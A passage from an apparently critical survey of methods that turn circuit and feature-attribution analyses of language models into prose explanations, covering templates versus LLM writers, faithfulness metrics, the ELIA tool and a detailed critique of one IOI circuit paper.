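The training penalty helps explain the shortcut, because activating another feature in a later layer adds a lot to the penalty, while letting an already active feature write to one more layer adds little. In a comment on the post, one reader argued that such unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still differ. For explanations in words, the reply seems right, because a sentence like "the model first works out each XOR and then combines them" is a claim about the steps the model takes.

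The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. The researchers compared the two types of transcoder on Gemma-2-2B, which has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the single-layer graph, general features for present-tense verbs combine with features for words about selling. In the cross-layer graph, the prediction looks like pure memorisation, with hardly any general grammar involved. When the researchers steered the model against the present-tense features, it predicted "selling" instead, which supports the view that general grammar plays a role. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers concede that the cross-layer graph could be correct here.

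A sentence about this prompt should therefore name the replacement model and separate its graph from what happened in Gemma itself. One could write, "In a graph built from single-layer transcoders, features for present-tense verbs help produce 'sell', and steering Gemma against those features changes the word to 'selling'."

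## How templates and language models put circuit data into words

Putting a circuit into words can introduce errors even when the circuit is sound. Programs that turn data into prose used to rely on templates and handwritten rules. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey the shift to language models, whose explanations are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. They add that no method yet describes arbitrary circuits fully automatically.

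Much of the evidence therefore comes from a simpler task, describing feature attributions. These are scores for parts of the input, such as the words of a film review or the entries in a loan application. Like circuit results, they come as a table of names and signed numbers, so writers can make many of the same mistakes when describing them. Explanations of circuits leave more room for error because they usually also cover what the components do and how they connect.

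### One table, two explanations

A template is a fixed sentence with blanks that a program fills from the analysis. A language model instead receives the values in its prompt and composes free text. Here are invented results for an imaginary model on the Mary and John prompt:

| Head | Attends mainly to | Attention weight | Recovery when restored alone | Logit difference lost when ablated alone |
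|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | second "John" | 0.55 | 22% | 19% |
| 5.2 | "Mary" | 0.62 | 31% | 4% |
| 5.6 | "Mary" | 0.71 | −12% | −10% |

Head 5.6 works against the right answer, since restoring it lowers the logit difference and ablating it raises it. A simple template might pick the head with the highest recovery and produce this:

> The model predicts "Mary" because head 5.2 attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.62 and copies it to the output. Restoring this head alone recovers 31% of the lost logit difference.

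A language model might write:

> The model finds "Mary" in two steps. Head 4.7 attends to the second "John" and detects that the name has occurred before. Heads 5.2 and 5.6 use this signal to attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Head 5.2 is essential, since restoring it alone recovers 31% of the lost logit difference.

Checked against the table, the statements come out as follows:

| Statement | Template | Language model |
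|---|---|---|
| 5.2 attends to "Mary" | supported | supported |
| Restoring 5.2 alone recovers 31% | supported | supported |
| 5.2 copies "Mary" to the output | unsupported | unsupported |
| The model needs 5.2 | unsupported (suggested by "because") | unsupported |
| 4.7 attends to the second "John" | missing | supported |
| 4.7 detects the repetition | not claimed | unsupported |
| 4.7 guides 5.2 and 5.6 | not claimed | unsupported |
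| 5.6 helps to produce "Mary" | not claimed | unsupported |
| 5.6 works against "Mary" | missing | missing |
| Ablating 5.2 alone costs only 4% | missing | missing |

The template's numbers are right, and always will be if the program reads the correct cells. Its weakness is the fixed wording between the blanks, which describes every head as copying, even though nobody tested what head 5.2 writes. If head 4.7 had the highest recovery on the next prompt, the program would print that the model predicts "Mary" because head 4.7 attends to "John", "copying it to the output", which makes no sense. Mahale's template likewise ends with "copying the indirect object" on every prompt. A template also leaves out anything it has no blank for, in this case two of the three heads and all the ablation results.

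The model-written version covers more of the table and is easier to follow, but most of what it adds is unsupported. It assigns head 4.7 a role based only on where the head attends. It also connects 4.7 to the later heads, which would take path patching to establish. It treats head 5.6's attention to "Mary" as a contribution to the answer, but the measured effect has the opposite sign. It calls head 5.2 essential because restoring it helps, even though ablating it does little harm. The explanation resembles the published account of GPT-2 small, and a language model trained on that account could reproduce it without using the table.

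Either method could have produced a better sentence, such as "Restoring head 5.2 alone recovers 31% of the lost logit difference, but ablating it alone lowers the logit difference by only 4%." Producing this sentence requires no knowledge of what the head writes. A template with this wording could be used safely on every prompt, but it wouldn't explain the mechanism.

### Saliency maps as text

A saliency map is a feature attribution for text, with a score for each word. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, compared the two ways of writing on maps for BERT, a language model that had been set to classify film reviews and news articles. They treat the explanation as the result of two functions:

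$$S = e(W, m), \qquad S_V = v(W, S)$$

The explainer e takes the words W and the model m and produces the scores S. The verbaliser v turns the words and scores into a text, S_V. Feldhus and colleagues use "explainer-faithfulness" to mean agreement between the text and the scores. The verbaliser has no access to m, so it cannot check whether the scores accurately describe the model.

Their template program searches for groups of high-scoring words and inserts them into sentences such as "The words … are most important." For the other version, GPT-3.5 received each word followed by its score and a request to explain the prediction briefly. To measure how much of the map a text retains, they defined coverage as the share of the total attribution that belongs to the words it mentions:

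$$\text{coverage}(S_V) = \frac{\sum |v_i|}{\lVert S \rVert}$$

If the absolute scores add up to 2.0 and the words in the text account for 0.9, coverage is 45%. GPT-3.5 tended to leave out high-scoring words that look unimportant to a reader, such as function words. Coverage does not apply directly to circuits, because the effects of single heads may not add up to their combined effect.

Feldhus and colleagues describe their templates as faithful by design. The templates are faithful in which words they cite, but the phrases around those words are less clearly so. The list of interchangeable wordings includes both "salient" and "caused the model to predict this outcome", though the second is a much stronger claim.

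GPT-3.5 made errors that a template cannot make. In one review it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", and in a news article it picked out "group" and "growth", two of the words with the lowest scores. It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of the film reviews, where it apparently tended to confuse a score that counts against the prediction with negative sentiment. In 47.5% of the reviews and 90% of the news articles, it also added associations that are not in the map.

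Readers preferred GPT-3.5's explanations anyway. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics rated their helpfulness at 5.80 out of 7 for film reviews, compared with 4.46 for templates. When they had to guess BERT's prediction from the text and an explanation, they were right 94% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 88% with templates. On news articles, they were right 78% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 80% with templates, but they still rated GPT-3.5's explanations as more helpful.

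Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model, T5, to predict BERT's answer from the explanation alone. On news articles, T5 was right 92% of the time with templates and 69% with GPT-3.5, which they take as confirming their doubts that GPT-3.5's texts are faithful. The comparison may not be fair, because the templates and GPT-3.5's texts were probably tested on different examples. The GPT-3.5 scores correspond to whole numbers of examples in the small sets chosen for the human study, but the template scores do not. BERT had misclassified nearly half of the news articles in the small set.

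Templates also did better in a newer comparison, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an attribution method found the sentence that most influenced each answer. A template quoted this sentence, while GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as one fluent sentence without adding facts. GPT-5-mini then tried to predict how the model would answer a different question about the passage. Its exact-match rate rose by 10 to 17 percentage points with the template, depending on the model, and by only about 2 with the rewrite.

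Part of this advantage may come from quoting the passage, which GPT-5-mini's prompt did not otherwise include. In one case the template quotes a sentence saying that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The rewrite keeps the patent but drops the invention, so only the template would help with a question about 1804. The choice of sentence also mattered: for Llama-3, quoting the most influential sentence gave a gain of 17 points, compared with 4.5 for a random one. Even a correct template gave a gain close to zero when it named only the most influential word, as in "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'".

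### When the table conflicts with expectations

The errors matter most when the data are surprising, because that is when readers most need the explanation. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on SHAP tables, which divide a prediction among input features using Shapley values. The predictions came from small statistical models and led to unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling or law school admission. Each explanation had to cover the three features with the largest effects. The researchers checked whether it gave the right value for each feature, the right direction of its effect (the sign) and the right order of importance (the rank):

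| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

All five models copied most values correctly, but the smaller ones often got the sign of a feature's effect wrong. In 86% of the sign errors, the model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two smallest models made this error for more than half of the helpful features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

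Some errors come from the models' prior expectations. In the data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour every time. GPT-4o-mini reversed the direction of this effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Other errors seem to come from the need for a story that fits the prediction. In a third of the student cases, all three main features pointed towards passing, but the student was predicted to fail. Two of the models described strengths as risks in these cases, and told students who had never failed a class that their record showed past challenges. A writer working from a circuit table that accounts for only part of a behaviour has a similar problem, since the listed heads may not be enough to explain the answer.

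Good results on familiar data can hide this problem. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) compares explanations before and after removing the input feature that best matches a language model's expectations and retraining the predictor. A plain language model's faithfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.60, where random explanations score 0.5. A system that checked each claim in its draft with analysis tools scored 0.70 before and 0.71 after. The plain model therefore did slightly better when its expectations were right. The indirect object circuit is just as familiar to language models, so an accurate account of it is weak evidence that a model can describe a new circuit from data.

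### Rules for the calculation, a model for the wording

In a mixed design, a program does the calculation and a language model phrases the result. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, for example, uses a language model only to put into words the scores that other methods have already computed, not to explain the classifier's decision itself.

For the invented circuit, a program could pass the language model a summary like this:

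- Largest recovery from restoring one head: 5.2, 31%
- Logit difference lost when 5.2 alone is ablated: 4%
- Heads that work against the right answer: 5.6
- Copying tests: none
- Connections tested: none

The last two lines cover gaps that the language model would otherwise probably fill itself. The program has also done the ranking and arithmetic, so the model cannot choose a head by its attention weight or add up recoveries that are not additive.

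Such a summary lowers the risk of error but doesn't remove it, so a person or program still has to check the finished text. The prompts in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues already ranked the features and gave their signed values, but the smaller models still got many of them wrong. The prompts also stated that the predictor had not used the students' health, but nearly half the times GPT-4o-mini mentioned health, it wrote that health had affected the outcome.

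### Checking the text against the data

The accuracy figures for the five models come from a method that Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed for SHAP explanations. A second language model reads the finished text and records the rank, sign and value that it gives for each feature. A program then compares these entries with the original table and computes

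$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct entries}}{\text{number of entries found in the text}}$$

An explanation that states two values, both correct, scores 100% even if it omits a third, so omissions need a separate measure.

The second model can also make mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose one from a company whose models had written none of the explanations, and did not show it the correct answers. They checked 100 of its readings by hand and found 94 fully correct. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) turns the check into a loop. When an entry does not match, another model looks up the right value in the table and gives the writing model specific corrections.

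Some claims have no counterpart in the table. For example, a sentence about a football team that lost its chance of an award through fouls includes the background knowledge that "aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such statements assumptions and explore scoring them by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For instance, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". However, they make clear that perplexity measures only plausibility.

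A checker for circuit explanations should mark a statement about a role or connection, such as "head 5.2 copies the name", as unsupported when the analysis contains no relevant experiment, however likely the statement may be. To do this, it would need entries for roles and connections as well as for numbers.

### ELIA

ELIA (Explainable Language Interpretability Analysis) applies claim-by-claim checking to circuits. Eidt and Feldhus (2026) present it in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* as a web application for non-specialists. It analyses OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model that can read images, to write the explanations.

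Users can choose from three analyses. Attribution maps show how strongly each input token influenced each output token. Function vector analysis compares the model's internal state on a prompt with its average state on known tasks, such as naming capitals or translating into German. Circuit tracing uses a cross-layer transcoder to build a graph of features and their connections.

The design is a mixed one. For attribution maps, Qwen receives an image of the map and a summary, computed by rules, of the most influential tokens. For circuits it receives an image of the graph and a summary of the main features' activity. Qwen has also written the label of each feature, based on the tokens that activate it most. (Labels for groups of features raise problems of their own.)

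After writing an explanation, Qwen reads it again and lists every factual claim. A program compares claims about quantities with the stored data. For more abstract claims, such as "Early layers handle syntax", Qwen judges whether the claim is plausible given the data. The user then sees each claim marked as verified or contradicted, along with the evidence. Eidt and Feldhus report these results:

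| Analysis | Explanation of | Claims verified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | saliency | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
| Attribution | integrated gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| Attribution | occlusion | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |
| Function vectors | placement of the prompt | 23 of 24 | 95.8% |
| Function vectors | function types | 47 of 47 | 100% |
| Function vectors | categories | 44 of 48 | 91.7% |
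| Function vectors | change across layers | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| Circuits | whole graph | 45 of 46 | 97.8% |
| Circuits | part of the graph | 132 of 137 | 96.4% |
| Circuits | single features | 120 of 125 | 96.0% |

The paper's text reports "uniformly perfect scores" for circuits, but the counts in its table are more reliable, with 297 of 308 claims verified (96.4%).

The same model, Qwen, writes the explanation, extracts the claims and judges some of them. If it misses a claim, that claim is never checked, and if it rates its own sentence as plausible, the claim passes. Eidt and Feldhus recognise this circularity. They run the checker with fixed settings so that its results are repeatable, compare claims directly with the data where they can, and restrict Qwen's judgments with hard-coded rules and lists of permitted synonyms. In their view, these measures effectively prevent the model from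 confirming its own hallucinations.

The examples in the paper's appendix cast doubt on that. One circuit explanation includes the claim that high activations "suggest a strong confidence in the model's output." The checker marks this as verified on the grounds that late layers generally combine information to produce the output. That principle has no bearing on confidence, which one could read directly from the output probabilities. The checker also accepts a claim that early layers encode the basic elements of the text, citing a "well-established general principle". Such claims would pass for almost any circuit, so verifying them reveals little about this one.

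Numerical checks can also be too lenient. According to one attribution explanation, the token "of" linked "capital" to "France" and so ensured that the model correctly answered "Paris". The checker marked this claim as verified because the token's average score of 0.15 exceeded a threshold of 0.08. The score supports the claim that "of" had some influence, but not that it made the link or ensured the answer. The shares of claims marked as verified therefore probably overstate how many claims the data support.

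Even a perfect score would show only that the text agrees with the analysis, and the circuit analysis describes the transcoder rather than OLMo-2 itself. In Eidt and Feldhus's causal test, ablating the features and paths they had identified changed the output probability much more than ablating random ones. This is evidence that those parts matter, but not that the sentences describe their roles correctly. According to one explanation, a "country names" feature in layer 31 likely plays a crucial role in identifying "Paris". To verify this, the checker matched the phrase to the feature's label, which Qwen had also written. Testing the claim would require suppressing that feature in OLMo-2 and measuring whether "Paris" became less likely.

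### ELIA's study with students

Eidt and Feldhus also tested ELIA with 18 undergraduate computer science students, most of whom had little or moderate experience of language models. Each student used all three analysis pages, rated them and answered three multiple-choice questions per page, which took about an hour in total. Students with the least experience answered 95% of the questions correctly, those with moderate experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

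In the conference proceedings abstract, Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA "effectively leveled the playing field". Another version of the paper more cautiously suggests that the system reduced barriers to comprehension. The data barely support even this weaker claim. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so a strong relationship remains possible. Almost everyone also got nearly every question right, possibly because the questions were easy, which left little room for experience to make a difference.

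The study had no comparison group without the written explanations, so its results cannot separate their effect from that of the interactive graphics. The students also often relied on the facilitator for context, and many found the main circuit graph overwhelming. The interviews and ratings are more useful as feedback on the design. Students preferred displays they could explore and found the attribution heatmap confusing.

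Readers in the study rated how plausible the explanations were, but the study did not test whether they could tell a true explanation from a false one. Their preference for GPT-3.5's saliency texts shows that readers can give high ratings to explanations with serious errors. A follow-up could give one group the graphs without the text and plant false claims in some of the other group's explanations.

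## A direct comparison of template and language-model explanations

Most comparisons of templates with language models use feature attributions, but Mahale's paper, based on a master's thesis at Hochschule Trier, uses circuits. Mahale used a template and a language model to explain indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small from the same circuit analysis. According to the abstract, the language model's explanations beat the template's by 64% on quality, and the circuit-based explanations achieve 100% sufficiency.

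The quality score depends on which names and percentages a text mentions, so a higher score does not show that language models write better explanations. The sufficiency score is not evidence that those explanations are faithful, because it is computed from a fixed list of six heads and would be the same whatever either explanation said about them.

### Six heads from 50 prompts

Mahale used 50 prompts built from two sentence patterns. Both patterns put the indirect object first, as in "Mary and John", and GPT-2 small got every prompt right. To find the important heads, Mahale patched one head at a time and measured what share of the 6.89-logit gap between the average corrupted result (−3.53) and the average clean result (3.36) each patch recovered.

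The effects of the six listed heads add up to 61.4%, including 17.4% for head 9.9. The abstract describes the heads as "accounting for 61.4% of the logit difference", but single-head experiments can't establish this, because the sum of effects measured one at a time need not equal the joint effect. Restoring all six heads in the same run would have measured the joint effect directly.

Mahale then used the template and the language model to turn the analysis into sentences, and compared the two sets of explanations on 30 prompts. The paper does not name the language model, which matters because such descriptions vary a good deal with the model and the exact prompt, as Feldhus and Kopf point out. The result therefore applies to one unknown combination of model and prompt.

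### Where the faithfulness scores come from

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were originally scores for highlighted text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. These passages are called rationales. A model can also produce a rationale for its own answer, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model had relied on it. They proposed two measurements, both of which run the model again on altered text:

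$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here m(x)_j is the probability that the model gives its original answer j on the full text x, and r is the rationale. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. If its confidence falls to 30% without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If its confidence is 85% with only the highlighted words, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the rationale.

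The scores can distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that rationales based on attention weights agreed best with the passages people had marked. Rationales from LIME, a method that estimates each word's influence by rerunning the model on altered texts, agreed less well with people but had higher comprehensiveness (0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random rationales). The researchers presented these measures as a first attempt and said that how best to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

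*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) adapts both measurements to circuits by ablating heads instead of deleting words. Removing the important heads should do a lot of damage (comprehensiveness), while removing the unimportant ones should do hardly any (sufficiency). The second test amounts to running the circuit by itself, which is how Wang and colleagues obtained 87% for their 26-head circuit.

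*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scales the same test so that the intact model has a faithfulness of 1 and the fully ablated model has a faithfulness of 0. Its completeness score is simpler than Wang and colleagues' criterion. It measures only what remains when the circuit itself is ablated, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

Mahale's adaptation keeps the names from ERASER but changes the first measurement. In the notation used here, it comes to

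$$\text{sufficiency}(C) = \frac{\sum_{h \in C} \Delta_h}{LD_{\text{clean}}}$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(C) = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{without } C}}{LD_{\text{clean}}}$$

where Δ_h is the contribution of head h in logits. High scores are now good on both. Comprehensiveness still involves an ablation, but sufficiency is a sum of separate contributions, and at no point does the model run with only the six heads. Mahale then combines the two scores into their harmonic mean:

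$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{sufficiency} \times \text{comprehensiveness}}{\text{sufficiency} + \text{comprehensiveness}}$$

ERASER also reports an F1 score, but it measures the overlap between a model's rationale and the human one. It is not comparable to the F1 score defined as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

### The results for the six heads

Mahale compared the circuit with two baselines, one that selects heads by attention and one that selects them at random. The last column shows F1 recomputed from the rounded scores.

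| Heads | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, reported | F1, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-head circuit | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| Attention baseline | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| Random heads | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

Rounding can explain both differences of 0.1, so the arithmetic is consistent. A much bigger problem is that the heads activation patching identified as important scored less than half a percentage point higher than randomly chosen heads on the combined score.

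Mahale interprets the first row as evidence of distributed backup mechanisms. In this interpretation, the six heads can produce the behaviour, but other heads take over when they are removed, so removing them causes a drop of only 22%. This is reasonable, given the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. Redundancy in the model also lowers the F1 score, even when the explanation is accurate. If a model had two identical circuits, a text that correctly described one of them could have a sufficiency of 100% but a comprehensiveness of 0%, and therefore an F1 of 0.

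But backup heads do not explain the other two rows. Removing random heads reduced the logit difference by 28.8%, and removing the heads in the attention baseline reduced it by 26.6%. Both reductions were larger than the one from removing the six heads selected for their causal effect. Redundancy could lower the circuit's score, but there is no obvious reason it would make arbitrary heads matter more.

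The type of ablation might be responsible. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- the size of the units, such as whole heads or single features
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- the replacement value, such as zero, a mean or an activation from another prompt
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
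- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

Mahale does not state the replacement value. If it was zero, removing an early head that has nothing to do with names could still disrupt the layers that rely on its usual output. Random selection would pick such heads more often than patching does, which would inflate the random baseline's comprehensiveness. This is only a guess, which the code could confirm or rule out. But in the only version of the paper, from February 2026, Mahale promises to release the code upon publication, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

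Bayat Makou and colleagues use a more informative baseline. They compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all 100 of its random sets. They also ran the model twice for each circuit, once with everything outside the circuit ablated and once with the circuit itself ablated. If a circuit is necessary, accuracy in the second run should be close to zero. The six IOI heads fall far short of that standard, since the model keeps 78% of its logit difference without them.

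### How 61.4% becomes 100%

Six heads account for 61.4% of an effect but are 100% sufficient for it. Mahale does not explain this discrepancy, but it may arise because the two percentages have different denominators. The effects are shares of 6.89 logits, the whole distance from the corrupted to the clean result, whereas sufficiency is a share of the clean logit difference, 3.36.

If the contributions in the sufficiency formula are the same patching effects, the six heads contribute 0.614 × 6.89 = 4.23 logits. Dividing by 3.36 gives 126%, which a cap at 100% would reduce to the published figure. A cap would also explain why Mahale reports sufficiency as 100.0 ± 0.0, since zero variation between prompts would be surprising without one.

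On this reading, "100% sufficient" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a set of heads needs to contribute only 3.36 logits, or 49% of the gap, to qualify. The corrupted run starts with a logit difference of −3.53, so adding 3.36 would raise it to −0.17, and the model would still give the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one.

The six heads do better than that, but not by much. If their effects did add up, restoring all of them would raise the logit difference to −3.53 + 4.23 = 0.70, which is the right preference at about a fifth of its usual strength. The actual figure could be higher or lower because the heads interact, and only running the experiment would show which. Either way, the 100% figure, compared with the 87% of Wang and colleagues, does not show that six heads do the job better than 26.

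The same formula makes the random baseline hard to understand. A sufficiency of 46.7% corresponds to 1.57 logits. If each random set also had six heads, the average head would have to contribute 0.26 logits, and all 144 heads together would contribute 38, more than five times the gap they are supposed to explain. Individual effects can add up to more than the total effect, but patching studies of this task find that a few heads have large effects and most have almost none. A random set of six contains only 0.25 circuit heads on average. So either the draws were unusual, or the baseline's sufficiency was not the simple sum the formula describes.

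The low sufficiency of the attention baseline is easier to believe. A method that chooses heads by attention could easily select the two negative name movers, whose contributions would cancel much of what the other heads add.

### Scores from altered runs

Even a correctly computed score of this kind has a weakness unrelated to circuits. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) inflated ERASER's scores without improving any explanation, by placing a wrapper around a text classifier. The wrapper detects whether an input is an ordinary text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed, which is easy because texts with missing pieces look strange. It passes on the classifier's answer unchanged for ordinary texts, but reports full confidence for a rationale alone and no confidence for a text without its rationale.

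On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's rationales from 0.38 to 0.82. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any method in the comparison scored without this change. Neither the explanations nor the accuracy on ordinary reviews changed.

Like the wrapper, GPT-2 small behaves differently when a part of it is removed, although it was not designed to manipulate the score. Its backup heads lower comprehensiveness for the same reason that the wrapper raises it. The score depends on how the system behaves when damaged, while the explanation describes the intact system. A comprehensiveness of 22% is therefore good evidence that the model can manage without the six heads, but weaker evidence about how much they do in the intact model. The paper's own patching results suggest that they do quite a lot.

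### Why the scores cannot compare the two writers

All three faithfulness scores take a set of heads as input, not the text of an explanation. Mahale computed them for the same six heads in both cases, so the template and the language model both score 100%, 22.0% and 36.0%. An explanation that swapped the heads' roles, or claimed that they all attend to the full stop, would get the same scores.

The texts do not mention all six heads. One of the paper's two example sentences names two heads, and the other names only head 9.9. In Mahale's effect table, the two heads together account for 23.7% of the gap, and head 9.9 accounts for 17.4%. The heads that neither sentence mentions account for another 37.7%, so both sentences omit most of the circuit's measured effect.

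Applying the sufficiency formula to the heads that each sentence cites would at least give the sentences different scores:

| Heads in the score | Share of the 6.89-logit gap | Sufficiency by the same formula |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 61.4% | 126%, or 100% if capped |
| The two in one example | 23.7% | 49% |
| Head 9.9 in the other | 17.4% | 36% |

These values are based on average effects and are subject to the formula's problems. They still show that "our explanations achieve 100% sufficiency" isn't true of the explanations in the ordinary sense of "sufficiency". A reader given only the one-head sentence would know about a component that restores 17.4% of the lost logit difference.

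Scoring the cited heads would be an improvement, but it would test only claims about which components matter. Detecting a wrong role or an invented connection requires intervening on the specific role or connection that the sentence asserts.

### What the quality score rewards

The comparison between template and language-model explanations uses only the quality score, which was 99% for the language model and 60% for the template. The gap is 39 percentage points, and the 64% in the abstract is the relative improvement.

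The score comes from a checklist that gives a text credit for containing items such as head names and percentages. The appendix lists five criteria, though they differ from those in the main text. Five equally weighted criteria would fit the results rather well. A fixed template sentence that always met three of them would score 60% on every prompt. The language model's 30 texts would require 150 checks, and passing 148 would give 98.7%, which rounds to 99% and is 64% higher than 60%. If Mahale calculated the scores this way, the template missed the same two items on all 30 prompts rather than failing in a variety of ways.

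Adding two blanks to the template would fix this. The template Mahale describes in the methods already has a blank for an attention percentage, but the scored example lacks it. The experiment therefore compared a language model with a shorter template than the one described. The model's free text included more of the requested items than a sentence with no room for them, so we learn little from this about the two methods.

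A checklist can also reward a false statement. Consider this invented explanation:

> The model predicts "Mary" because head 9.9, a name mover, produces 66.5% of the answer, while 17.4% of its attention goes to "Mary".

The explanation contains the right head, the right role, the right name and two percentages from the analysis, but the percentages are swapped. Checking it against the table would catch this error, while checking only that these items are present would not. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues designed the first kind of check for feature attributions.

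The language model's actual sentence has a subtler form of the same problem. It adds the figure 66.5% to the template's example, but this figure measures head 9.9's attention to "Mary" rather than the head's effect on the answer. The extra figure still earns credit on a checklist that includes percentages as a criterion.

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes a much stricter audit for texts that explain predictions from student data. Each text must state a baseline, the contributions of the features it cites and a residual for everything else, and these must add up to the prediction. It must also give each cited feature's actual value and the size and direction of its effect. The audit rejects any number that cannot be traced back to the analysis. A further check tests whether the cited features are the influential ones. In simulations,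 where the researchers know which variables matter, they record how often a text cites noise.

Under rules like these, a writer describing head 9.9 would have to attribute 17.4% of the effect to it and 44.0% to the other five heads, and report the remaining 38.6% as unaccounted for. The 66.5% attention figure would fail the audit unless attention were treated as a separate kind of entry with its own label. The rules would need some adjustment for circuits, because the shares come from separate experiments, and making them add up to 100% does not mean that the heads' effects combine by addition. Still, reporting the 38.6% residual would make it hard to give the impression that one head explains the answer.

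### Roles from a table or from memory

Mahale's table calls head 10.0 a backup name mover, but Wang and colleagues found that it is a name mover with a large direct effect on the answer in the intact model. An explanation that called it a backup would mislead readers into thinking the head is on standby.

The label also fits badly with Mahale's own data. Head 10.0 is on the list because restoring it, with the other name movers still in place, recovered part of the logit difference. One would not expect this of a head that takes over only when the others fail.

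Neither the template nor the language model could have detected this from the effect sizes alone. A template copies whatever label the table contains. A language model may do the same, or it may substitute a label memorised in training, since the IOI circuit has been public since 2022. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings on at least one of six circuit-analysis tasks. If a language model called head 10.0 a name mover despite the table, its sentence would be closer to the truth about GPT-2 small but less faithful to the data it was given. An evaluation on such a famous circuit cannot distinguish an explanation based on the results from one based on the literature, and both would get full marks on a checklist.

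### Confidence and failure categories

Mahale also asked whether explanations are more faithful when the model is more confident, and found no correlation (r = 0.009). Faithfulness here is again that of the six heads, whose sufficiency is 100% on every prompt, so only comprehensiveness can vary. The correlation therefore tests whether the model depends more on these heads when it is more confident. It would still be useful to know whether the explanations themselves are more faithful then, since users might trust an explanation because the model seemed sure of its answer.

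The data allow only a rough answer even to that. With 50 prompts, a correlation of 0.009 is compatible with true values from about −0.27 to 0.29, so a modest relationship in either direction remains possible. Mahale's prompts also cover a narrow range, because the model answered all of them correctly, and confidence matters most as a warning when an answer might be wrong. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on a more varied set of IOI prompts and chose the task because the model gets some prompts wrong. (Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% is how often the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, which may be an easier standard.)

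The paper sorts the cases where explanations diverge from the mechanism into three categories, one of which concerns missing cited heads. This is a good idea, and more useful than an average score to someone who wants to improve the system that writes the explanations. However, using one fixed list of heads for every prompt could itself cause some of these failures. For example, in Franco and colleagues' prompt-specific circuits, name mover 9.6 appears in the representative circuit for one order of the names but not for the other.

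All of Mahale's prompts have the same order, so a fixed list of heads should work better on them than on a mixed set. But Franco and colleagues also find differences between prompts with the same order, so a list based on averages can still include a head that contributes little to a particular answer. If an explanation cites that head, the mistake comes from applying the average to that prompt, and a better writer would not correct it. The remedy is to run the patching experiment on that prompt and give the writer those results instead.

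## Labelling the parts of an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps estimated influences for a single prompt and can contain hundreds of features. Unlike the attention heads in the circuit for indirect object identification, these features have no published roles that a writer can look up. Before anyone can write "the model recalls Texas and then its capital", someone has to sort the features into a few supernodes and name each one. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that this takes one to two hours per graph by hand.

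Several recent methods produce the labels automatically. They differ in what writes the labels, and even more in how researchers test them.

### Grouping neurons by their inputs and outputs

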